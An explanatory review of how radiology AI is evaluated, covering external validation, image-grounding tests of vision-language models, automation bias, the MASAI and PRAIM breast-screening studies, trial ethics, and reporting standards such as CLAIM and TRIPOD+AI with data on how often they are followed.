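Temporal validation, which tests a system on later data from the same hospital, is cheaper than external validation and closely matches the conditions in which a hospital keeps using a system it helped to train. But shortcuts based on the hospital's scanners or markers will usually still work a year later, so temporal validation will usually fail to reveal them.

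Algorithms usually perform worse at new hospitals. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 86 algorithms in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* and found that 81% performed worse on external data. The drop was at least 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale for 49% of the algorithms, and at least 0.10 for 24%. The review covers only algorithms with published external tests, so it can't show how the many untested ones would perform.

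An AUC can drop from 0.90 to 0.85 at a second hospital because more of its patients have early disease, which is harder to diagnose anywhere, and not because the network was badly trained. Conversely, an external test set full of obvious cases will inflate the AUC. Samala, Drukker and colleagues (2024), in *AI and machine learning in medical imaging*, therefore call for external data that also represent the intended use and patients. They caution that a system can pass every conventional test in a controlled environment and still not be ready for clinical use.

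A test at one external hospital also samples only one hospital. Ten thousand scans from it would give a very precise estimate of performance there, but almost no information about how much performance varies between hospitals. Testing 500 scans from each of 20 hospitals uses the same number of scans and is far more informative for another hospital deciding whether to buy the model.

### When a model can answer without the image

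General vision-language models can answer written questions about many kinds of scan, so researchers often test them with exam-style benchmarks. These tests can fail in a new way, because the wording of a question can give away the answer. Public questions and answers may also have been in the model's training data, which is another form of leakage.

*RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) gave models the questions from two older benchmarks, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, without the images. The models still answered 11.5% to 33% correctly. On open-ended questions from a new benchmark designed to remove clues to the answer from the question text, they answered 2% to 10% correctly. They seldom pointed out that the image was missing.

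Removing the image lowers some models' accuracy much more than others'. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), four models answered 60 Italian clinical questions that required an image. Replacing the image with a blank placeholder lowered accuracy by 27.9 percentage points for one model but only 2.4 for another. With 60 questions, a difference of a few points could easily be chance, but the gap between those two models is much larger.

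A more revealing test is to swap in another patient's scan. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues did this with eight open-weight systems and 2,548 yes-or-no questions in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026). If a system correctly answers that an X-ray shows an effusion, its answer should stay the same when the replacement X-ray also shows one and change when it doesn't. The table shows how often six of the systems changed an initially correct answer.

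| System | Accuracy | Changed, same finding | Changed, opposite finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (medical) | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

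LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it was reversed. Both scored below a medical language model that received no images. The other three models used the X-ray, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the finding was reversed and changed about a quarter of them when it stayed the same. Some of those latter changes are understandable, since the second patient's disease may have been harder to see.

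The mix of questions explains much of the text-only model's success. The model scored 91.8% on one block of 452 questions because the finding was always present and the model nearly always answered yes. In a more balanced block, its accuracy was 46.4%. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, would have revealed this, because any system that always gives the same answer scores 50% on it.

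Researchers can also edit the patient's own scan. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) found that models could keep giving the same answer after the lesion had been removed.

### Vision-language models and radiologists in 2026

In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the systems scored 50% to 73%. The labels came from radiology reports, which may account for some of the radiologists' apparent errors. The study left out the leading proprietary models, which have improved quickly.

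The best score on a difficult benchmark can rise sharply within months. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported that radiologists diagnosed 83% of its 50 cases correctly and the best model, GPT-5, only 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45% for trainees. The lead over the trainees is about three cases and could be due to chance, since the Wilson interval for 25 of 50 runs from 0.37 to 0.63. The rise from 30% to 51% is much harder to attribute to chance.

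The second version, RadLE 2.0, compared 16 models with radiologists on 200 cases, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists in raw accuracy. The main score also took confidence into account. A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. On this score, the radiologists earned 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, earned 758.

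This scoring can change the ranking considerably. A model that answered all 200 cases with full confidence and got 60% right would gain 1,200 points and lose 800, for a total of 400. If it had given no answer for half of the cases it got wrong, it would have scored 800 with the same number of correct diagnoses. This measure suits a system that can pass difficult cases to a radiologist, but it matters less if a radiologist will read every scan anyway.

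Developers have since released newer versions of several of these models, so the scores are already somewhat dated. RadLE also consists of deliberately difficult cases, so a hospital cannot use either version of it to estimate what share of ordinary pneumonias a model would miss.

Harrison.ai, whose joint venture trained its chest X-ray product on I-MED's scans, announced in *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5, a Radiology Foundation Model* (2026) that its model had passed the short-case exam taken by UK radiology trainees. No other model in its evaluation passed. An exam pass shows broad competence on selected cases, but a hospital would still need to know the model's sensitivity and false alarm rate for each condition in its own patients.

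*A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly one million brain imaging examinations from routine care. It outperformed leading general-purpose models at diagnosing, locating and describing abnormalities, on both internal and international datasets. It was also better than leading OpenAI and Google models at resisting misleading clinical assumptions. This is useful to test because the doctor who orders a scan often states a suspected diagnosis, and a model that merely repeats it adds no information.

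## Testing with clinicians and patients

A classifier can do well on stored scans and still make no difference to patients. The radiologist may ignore a correct flag, accept a wrong one, or have already seen the abnormality. Even a correct extra diagnosis helps only if earlier treatment improves the patient's outcome. To find out whether a system helps patients, researchers have to test it together with the people who use it, which they have done most thoroughly in breast screening.

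### Four kinds of study

| Study | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader study | Doctors read stored scans with and without AI | How advice changes their answers | How they act when a patient's care depends on the answer |
| Silent trial | The AI runs on new scans, but nobody treating the patients sees its output | Whether it works on a hospital's current patients and equipment | How doctors respond to it |
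| Prospective cohort | Doctors use the AI in routine care, and researchers compare the results with those of patients read without it | Detection, recalls and workload in practice | Whether the AI caused the difference |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients' scans get AI support | The effect of the whole procedure on patients | Which part of the procedure caused the effect, or whether it would hold elsewhere |

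Reader studies are the cheapest of these, and researchers can deliberately include wrong AI advice, which would be unethical with real patients. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, describes one in which 61 readers assessed 360 prostate MRI examinations. AI support raised their AUC from 0.882 to 0.916. But test sets usually contain far more disease than readers would see in a clinic, so readers may be more alert than usual. Their mistakes also have no consequences for patients.

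A silent trial can reveal technical faults before they affect anyone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 stored mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. The team then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without affecting care. The new data differed enough from the old that the team had to reset the threshold. However, if only the AI flags a woman during a silent trial, nobody investigates her, and it may take years to learn whether the AI was right.

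### How radiologists respond to advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured automation bias by giving radiologists wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images, and presented suggested grades as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct grade.

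| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody graded the mammograms without advice, so these drops reflect both the harm of wrong suggestions and the help of correct ones. A wrong grade also doesn't always change whether a woman needs more tests. Still, even the most experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

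A small study from July 2026 did include unaided reading. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers assessed 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. For the 14 cancers that the system missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, and eye tracking showed that they looked at these images slightly less closely. When the AI marked a healthy woman's mammogram, the readers' specificity instead rose from 21% to 39%, perhaps because some of the marks carried low risk scores.

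AI support can help on average while harming particular patients. Suppose a system flags 85 of 100 cancers. Without it, a radiologist finds 70 of those 85 and 10 of the other 15. With it, the radiologist finds 80 of the 85 but only 6 of the 15. The total rises from 80 to 86, but at least four patients miss a diagnosis they would have had without the system. If the system's misses are concentrated in one group of patients or one type of tumour, the radiologist will get worse at finding those cancers. Human review is therefore a weaker safeguard against hidden subgroup failures than it seems.

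Radiologists can also give AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. The team varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither, and scored their diagnoses against the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists. Seeing the clinical history improved diagnoses on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain.

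Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes that together fit this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. Suppose a haze on the X-ray raises a radiologist's estimate of pneumonia from 10% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by nine. The AI responds to the same haze and also reports 50%. A radiologist who counts this as new evidence multiplies the odds by nine again and arrives at 90%, although the AI has added no new information.

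Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist with AI support. Radiology Business reports in *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* that one of the team, Pranav Rajpurkar, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have proposed a similar approach. The team's experiment used stored cases and an algorithm from 2019, so it is better evidence of how people combine information than of what current software can add.

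In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could predict which radiologists benefit from AI. They studied 140 radiologists who assessed X-rays for 15 findings. On a 100-point error scale, the effect of AI ranged from about 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict who benefited. The team overlaps with Agarwal's and the two papers probably share data, so they don't count as independent evidence.

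Radiologists' skill didn't reliably predict how much they benefited from AI. A simpler analysis would have suggested that weaker radiologists gained more, because a radiologist who happens to misjudge a case the first time will tend to do better on it the second time, with or without AI. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, this pattern disappeared. The AI's own errors mattered much more than skill. Dratsch and colleagues found that experience may still offer some protection when the advice is wrong, but a hospital can't assume that AI support is safe for senior staff or most useful to junior staff.

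Later findings are mixed. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026) pooled studies of a three-dimensional form of mammography and found that AI support did not significantly improve the performance of junior or senior radiologists. Explaining the AI's predictions may not help much. The review of human–AI interaction cites a randomised experiment in which biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points, even when the predictions came with explanations.

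Doctors' own skills may also decline as they use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors' unaided detection of adenomas, growths that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. Other changes over the same period could explain the drop, but a trial that measures only performance with AI would not detect such a loss.

### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

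In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI tested whether AI could replace most of the second readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Commercial software called Transpara scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to display only after reading the images themselves.

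PRAIM, a German study, was larger but not randomised. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use software from the company Vara, where some of the authors worked. The software tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again.

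| | MASAI: AI | MASAI: standard | PRAIM: AI | PRAIM: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| PPV of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | not reported | not reported |

In the MASAI trial, AI support increased cancer detection by 29%, with only seven more false positives (772 against 765). Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, or 44% fewer with AI. Radiologists in the AI group also rejected many of the software's warnings, recalling only 39% of the women whose mammograms it rated as extra high risk.

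Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. They tend to be aggressive, so their number is a better test of a screening method than the number of cancers it finds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reported MASAI's final results in January 2026. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The team had decided beforehand to count AI support as non-inferior if the data ruled out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met that criterion.

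The trial is therefore strong evidence that radiologists can do far fewer readings without many more cancers being missed. Lund University's announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, has the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases", which the confidence interval does not establish.

PRAIM's results depend much more on statistical adjustment. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before deciding which software to open, and some used the AI viewer for the easy cases and their usual viewer for the rest. The team learned of this only during the study and had to change its analysis. Before adjustment, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and recalls were 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. The adjusted figures in the table give the most weight to mammograms that had a similar chance of being in either group, given the radiologists involved and the AI's tag. After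 this adjustment, recalls were lower with AI.

Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment with a placebo analysis, in which the true effect should be zero. The estimate was 0.8%, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the analysis did not rule out a remaining bias of ten percentage points, more than half of the 17.6% increase in detection that they reported. The alerts are more direct evidence that the software helped. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and the accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

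PRAIM could not measure the workload saved because the team could time readings only in the AI group. Radiologists in that group spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others, but normal mammograms are probably quicker to read even without AI.

### Why finding more cancers need not mean fewer deaths

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms in the patient's lifetime. The patient may have surgery and radiotherapy without benefit. Doctors can't identify these patients, so researchers estimate their number by comparing groups. One study of UK screening without AI estimated that 3.7% of the cancers found were overdiagnosed, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*. That rate may not apply to the extra cancers AI finds, which standard reading would not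 have found at that screening.

The main concern is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that are still confined to the milk ducts and may never spread. PRAIM found one additional cancer per 1,000 women, including 0.6 additional cases of DCIS per 1,000. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance.

MASAI's results are more encouraging. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and low-grade DCIS did not increase. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes this as a sign of "genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". But 33 of the 53 invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade.

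The cancer counts are another reason for caution. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Screening with AI found 76 more, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed between screenings. Apart from chance, the other 65 must be cancers that would otherwise have come to light after the follow-up period or not at all. Many would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner could benefit patients if earlier treatment works better, but some may be overdiagnosed.

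These cancers also affect the reported sensitivity, because only interval cancers count as missed:

AI group: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Control group: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

An overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success here, so sensitivity would rise even if AI found nothing but harmless cancers.

Earlier detection can also make survival look better without postponing death. A woman who dies of breast cancer at 68 survives five years after diagnosis if doctors find the cancer at 63, and eight if they find it at 60. Only comparing deaths between whole groups avoids this problem, and Sánchez notes that MASAI did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. If 2 in 1,000 women would die of breast cancer within ten years and AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a trial would need about 750,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

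Large and aggressive interval cancers are the closest available substitute. In MASAI, there were 38 large interval cancers with AI and 48 without, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes with AI and 59 without. Both differences suggest a benefit but could be due to chance.

### Which women the results cover

MASAI enrolled women aged 40 to 80 and PRAIM those aged 50 to 69. In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age and breast density, but AI support produced more false positives than standard reading among women over 60. In PRAIM, detection rose by 12% to 23% in every subgroup by age, density and screening round, but the confidence intervals included zero for women in their fifties, women with dense breasts and women at their first screening.

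Neither study reported results by ethnicity. Swedish clinics don't routinely record it, for privacy reasons, although up to 35% of the women MASAI targeted have an immigrant background. The trial therefore can't show whether the software works equally well for them. The Google study checked for differences between demographic groups and found no systematic ones, but it tested the software, not the radiologists who would use it.

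Even if MASAI had recorded ethnicity, the trial's more than 100,000 women would have been too few to reliably compare interval cancer rates with and without AI in a smaller ethnic group. A group that made up a tenth of participants would be expected to have about eight interval cancers with AI and nine without. The confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.3 to 2.3, so interval cancers in that group could have doubled without the trial detecting the increase. Some of the trial's other groups were smaller still, such as the 113 women with a moderate hereditary risk, in whom screening found no cancers.

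Lobular cancers, a type that is often faint on a mammogram, were the main exception to the overall gain in detection in MASAI. Radiologists found 31 with AI and 40 without. The difference may be due to chance, but it isn't visible in the overall detection rate.

PRAIM included mammography machines from five manufacturers, while MASAI used one type of machine and one AI system. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez cites MASAI's single machine type and AI system, and the moderate to high experience of its radiologists, as reasons for caution about applying its results elsewhere.

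### Equipoise, consent and unseen warnings

Randomising patients is fair only if informed experts are unsure which group will do better, a condition known as equipoise. The MASAI trial met this condition in 2021 because AI might have caught cancers that two radiologists overlooked, but removing the second radiologist might also have caused cancers to be missed. The researchers therefore checked safety after about 80,000 women had been screened, when 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women had been detected with AI and 5.1 without.

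A similar trial would now be harder to justify in Sweden, because women in the control group would have to accept a lower chance of detection. Equipoise remains about overdiagnosis and deaths, and in countries where only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

A non-inferiority margin is also an ethical choice. MASAI's margin of 20% corresponds to about 19 additional interval cancers in a group the size of its control group. Choosing that margin meant accepting a risk of that size in return for a lighter workload. The women who bear the risk have at least as strong a claim to a say in that choice as the radiologists who save time.

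Neither study obtained individual written consent. In MASAI, invitation letters and text messages mentioned the trial and linked to a website, and women could opt out at their appointment. Only 172 of 106,106 did. In PRAIM, screening sites informed women about the AI, and an ethics committee waived consent. There is a good case for this approach, since the examination itself doesn't change and a trial limited to women who returned a form would be smaller and less representative. But for more than 90% of women in MASAI's AI group, the trial replaced a second radiologist with software. Many women would probably consider that more important than the involvement of AI, so an invitation should state it plainly. The low opt-out rate may reflect trust, or few women may have read the details.

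Trials also produce findings they weren't designed to study. In MASAI, five women recalled after screening had lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. The researchers excluded them from the analysis because the trial concerned breast cancer, although the diagnosis presumably mattered a great deal to the women.

A harder problem arises when software produces a warning that nobody sees. PRAIM's software analysed every mammogram, including those in the control group, where 3,140 met the criteria for an alert. The radiologists reading them had not opened the AI viewer, so no alert appeared. If alerts had been shown and had led to diagnoses at the same rate as in the AI group, they would have helped to find cancer in about 160 women. The two groups differed, so this is only a rough estimate.

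These women received normal care, and doctors have no general duty to act on software whose value is still uncertain. But a team that stores such warnings should decide beforehand what to do with them. In a silent trial, an independent radiologist could reasonably review the strongest warnings soon after the official reading. The trial would then not be completely silent, and some healthy women would undergo extra tests. Without this review, however, the team might find out years later that the software had flagged a cancer and nobody had checked the warning.

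### Whether to require randomised trials

The experiments with radiologists are the best argument for requiring trials, because accuracy on stored scans did not predict whether the AI would help the people using it. Nobody planning PRAIM foresaw that radiologists would switch between viewers, and randomisation would have prevented the switching from biasing the comparison. Screening also involves large numbers of healthy people, so a small increase in harm would affect many of them. A large trial is feasible, since MASAI recruited more than 100,000 women in 20 months by working within an existing programme.

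The strongest argument against requiring trials is that they are slow. MASAI enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. It used Transpara 1.7, which is no longer the latest version. In PRAIM, the manufacturer updated the AI models three times during the study. If every update needed a new trial, hospitals would always be using outdated software, and patients would wait years for improvements. A strict requirement might also come too late to affect practice, since many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

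An update can make an AI model better at recognising cancers that radiologists already find without making it better at recognising interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared Transpara 1.7 with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure hardly changed (44.5% compared with 45.0%).

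A sensible compromise is to require a randomised trial when AI takes on a new role, such as replacing a second reader, and a quicker check when only the software changes. The check could combine a test on stored scans with known outcomes and a short silent trial, subject to regulators' rules for updates. It would not show whether radiologists respond differently to the new version, for example because it marks more areas on each image. To measure that, a screening programme could keep randomly assigning a small share of mammograms to the previous version and compare recalls and interval cancers as results come in.

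## Reporting standards and regulators' rules, and whether they are followed

A developer can run every test described so far and publish none of the results, or skip the tests without telling anyone. Reporting standards and regulators' rules make this harder. Reporting standards, which groups of researchers write and journals can enforce, list what a paper or a dataset's documentation should contain. Regulators decide which products companies may sell and what evidence companies must submit first. One way to judge these rules is to ask whether anyone would have noticed a known failure if the developer had complied fully, such as the network that missed many collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain.

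### Standards for datasets

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the STANDING Together recommendations, 18 for people who create datasets and 11 for those who use them. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed.

Creators should state who chose the labels, how they were produced and which are at high risk of bias (item 1.3f). High-risk labels include those that depend on personal judgement and those used as proxies, such as healthcare costs as a proxy for need.

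Developers who use a dataset should name the groups that may be at risk of worse results (item 2.2a), then report performance for each, with a measure of uncertainty (item 2.2d). They should also search for unanticipated performance gaps (item 2.2e), either by checking a long list of patient attributes or by clustering. If they deliberately changed performance across groups, for example with separate thresholds, they should explain why and how (item 2.2f). Alderman and colleagues do not endorse or recommend such fairness methods, because research on their validity is still under way.

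### Standards for papers

The best-known standard for imaging papers is CLAIM, which first appeared in 2020. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) presents an update with 44 items, based on two rounds of voting by 72 experts.

Five of the items concern the reference standard. Authors should describe how they obtained it, why they chose it over the alternatives and what errors it may contain. They should also give the number and qualifications of the annotators and explain how they measured or resolved disagreements.

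Several items concern subgroups and errors:

- Item 36 covers the patients' characteristics and possible sources of bias, including "differences in treatment".
- Item 37 covers performance on every dataset, "including any demographic subgroups".
- Item 38 includes the instruction to "identify the subpopulation(s) for which the prediction model worked most and least effectively".
- Item 39 covers failure analysis. For a classifier, this means a table of predicted against actual categories. Authors should also consider showing examples of misclassified cases.

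TRIPOD+AI is for papers on any model that predicts a diagnosis or outcome, whether or not it uses images. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) has 27 main items. Authors should report any treatments the patients had received and how they handled these in the analysis (item 6c). They should state whether they assessed the outcome in the same way across social groups (item 8a) and, if the assessment required judgement, describe the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics (item 8b). They should also report performance in "any key subgroups", with confidence intervals (item 23a). No item requires an analysis of individual errors.

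STARD-AI, published in 2025, is a reporting standard for studies of diagnostic accuracy. It extends STARD 2015, under which authors should report how severe the disease was in the patients who had it, any analyses of how accuracy varied, and which of those analyses they had planned in advance.

### Standards for trials, appraisal and the whole life cycle

Under CONSORT-AI, which covers reports of randomised trials, authors should describe their analysis of the system's errors or justify not doing one. DECIDE-AI covers the earlier stage, when doctors first use a system with a small number of real patients. Here authors should list significant errors, with their frequency, apparent causes and possible effects on care.

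PROBAST+AI is for readers of studies, such as reviewers deciding which results to trust. It has 16 questions about model development and 18 about testing, covering the patients, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* describes the plan to develop PROBAST+AI alongside TRIPOD+AI. The researchers who reviewed COVID-19 models used the original PROBAST.

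FUTURE-AI (2025) recommends 30 practices covering every stage of a system from design to monitoring in hospitals. Under its fairness principle, developers should identify possible sources of bias, collect the patient attributes needed to test for them, and run the tests.

Nuclear medicine has its own guidance. RELAINCE (2022) recommends that every evaluation end in a specific claim that names the clinical task, the patients, the imaging process, how information is extracted from the image and the measure of performance. The recommendations by Herington and colleagues, from the same professional society, are broader and are based on the four ethical risks they identified.

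*Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a guide for specialists in dental and facial imaging, cautions against treating these overlapping standards as interchangeable. A complete report of a badly designed study would do well on CLAIM and poorly on PROBAST+AI.

### Would compliance have exposed the chest drain problem?

Suppose a developer tests a pneumothorax network on a dataset that doesn't record chest drains, and follows each standard in full.

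| Standard | Most relevant requirement | Would the failure have come to light? |
|---|---|---|
| STANDING Together | Search for gaps in unexpected groups | Probably, if the developer used clustering |
| CLAIM | Name the groups for which the model worked least well | Only if the developer looked beyond recorded groups |
| TRIPOD+AI | Describe treatments and how the analysis handled them | Perhaps, since drains are a treatment, but nobody has to compare results with and without them |
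| STARD-AI | Report any analyses of how accuracy varied | Not unless the developer had chosen to do one |
| CONSORT-AI | Analyse errors or justify not doing so | Perhaps, but only once the system is in a trial |
| DECIDE-AI | List significant errors and their apparent causes | Perhaps, if doctors noticed the missed cases |
| PROBAST+AI | Judge the patients, outcome and analysis | No, though a reviewer might object to the missing treatment data |
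| FUTURE-AI | Identify likely sources of bias and test for them | Only if somebody thought of drains |
| RELAINCE | State the task and patients that the claim covers | Yes, if the claim specified untreated patients |
| Herington and colleagues | Address efficacy and fairness toward marginalised groups | Unlikely, since untreated patients are not a marginalised group in the usual sense |

These are judgements about what each text requires, not experimental results. STANDING Together does best because it requires developers to search for groups that nobody named in advance. Clustering would probably have revealed the problem in the original study. But the attributes Alderman and colleagues list for a manual search are almost all demographic or social, so a developer who relied on that list could comply and still miss the problem.

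The RELAINCE guidelines take a different approach that might work just as well. If a company claims that its software detects pneumothorax in emergency patients who have not yet been treated, a test set made up largely of patients who already have chest drains doesn't support that claim.

### Items that need an analysis and items that need a sentence

Developers can satisfy some reporting items only by doing more work, such as calculating sensitivity by age group. These include items 2.2d and 2.2e of STANDING Together, items 37 to 39 of CLAIM and item 23a of TRIPOD+AI.

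Other items require only a statement. Item 14 of TRIPOD+AI covers any methods used to address fairness, and researchers who used none can write that. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their checklist is for describing what researchers did and "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model".

Even the more demanding items are not strictly required. Authors who use CLAIM can answer "No" or "Not applicable", ideally with an explanation. Under STANDING Together, developers who can't meet a recommendation should document and explain this, and treat it as a source of uncertainty that could contribute to harm. CONSORT-AI has a similar provision for error analysis.

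These exceptions are reasonable because no checklist fits every study, but they allow a paper to truthfully claim to follow CLAIM without reporting any subgroup results. Explaining an omission still has some value, because a hospital that read "we did not record whether patients had chest drains" would at least know what to check before buying the software.

### How far researchers follow CLAIM

*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Koçak et al., 2025) combined earlier reviews that had scored imaging papers against the 42-item 2020 version of the checklist. Among 421 papers with item-by-item scores, median compliance was 68%, so a typical paper omitted about a third of the items that applied to it. The middle half of the papers scored between 59% and 75%.

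At least half of the papers to which they applied lacked each of these 11 items:

- how the authors de-identified the data
- how they handled missing data
- how they chose the sample size
- measures of statistical significance and uncertainty
- methods for explaining the model's output, and how the authors checked them
- the number of patients included and excluded at each step
- the patients' demographic and clinical characteristics in each part of the dataset
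- estimates of diagnostic accuracy and their precision
- analysis of misclassified cases
- study registration
- access to the full protocol

Readers would need several of the missing items to find a subgroup on which a model fails. An overall compliance score doesn't reflect this, because it weights every item equally. If all 42 items applied, a paper could omit both the patients' characteristics and the failure analysis and still score 95%. A paper that omitted all 11 would score 74%, above the median.

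*Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a July 2026 review of software for detecting disease around dental implants, found similar results. Mean compliance was 73.3%, but no study had tested its model on external data or reported patients' characteristics for each part of the dataset.

The 68% is probably a little too high, since Koçak and colleagues counted partly reported items as reported. But some of the papers predate CLAIM, the earliest by decades, having been published in 1997. Compliance was higher in papers published after the checklist, but it did not rise significantly with publication year after 2020. Over the whole period, authors became less likely to explain their choice of reference standard, describe their annotation tools or report how much readers disagreed.

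The scores are also somewhat subjective. Two readers can disagree about whether a vague sentence satisfies an item, and only three of the 28 reviews that used more than one reader measured how consistent the scoring was. Tejani and colleagues point out that CLAIM was not designed as a scoring system. The list of commonly missing items is therefore more informative than the average score.

### What studies of commercial products report

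Hospitals buy products, so published tests of those products are more relevant to them than papers on experimental models. Walston and colleagues searched in November 2024 for studies that had tested commercially available radiology AI on external patients. They found 545 studies of 252 products.

| | Studies |
|---|---|
| All studies | 545 |
| Gave the number of patients by sex, age group or race/ethnicity | 392 |
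| Gave performance for any of these groups | 83 |
| Gave both | 77 |

The 77 studies (14%) covered 52 products. For the other 200, about four in five of the total, the review found no study that reported both how many patients were in a demographic group and how well the product worked for that group.

Of the 453 studies in which sex was relevant, 81% recorded it, but only 59 gave results for men and women separately. Sixty-seven studies gave results by age group, though 27 of them omitted the number of patients in each group. Only eight studies reported both patient numbers and performance by race or ethnicity.

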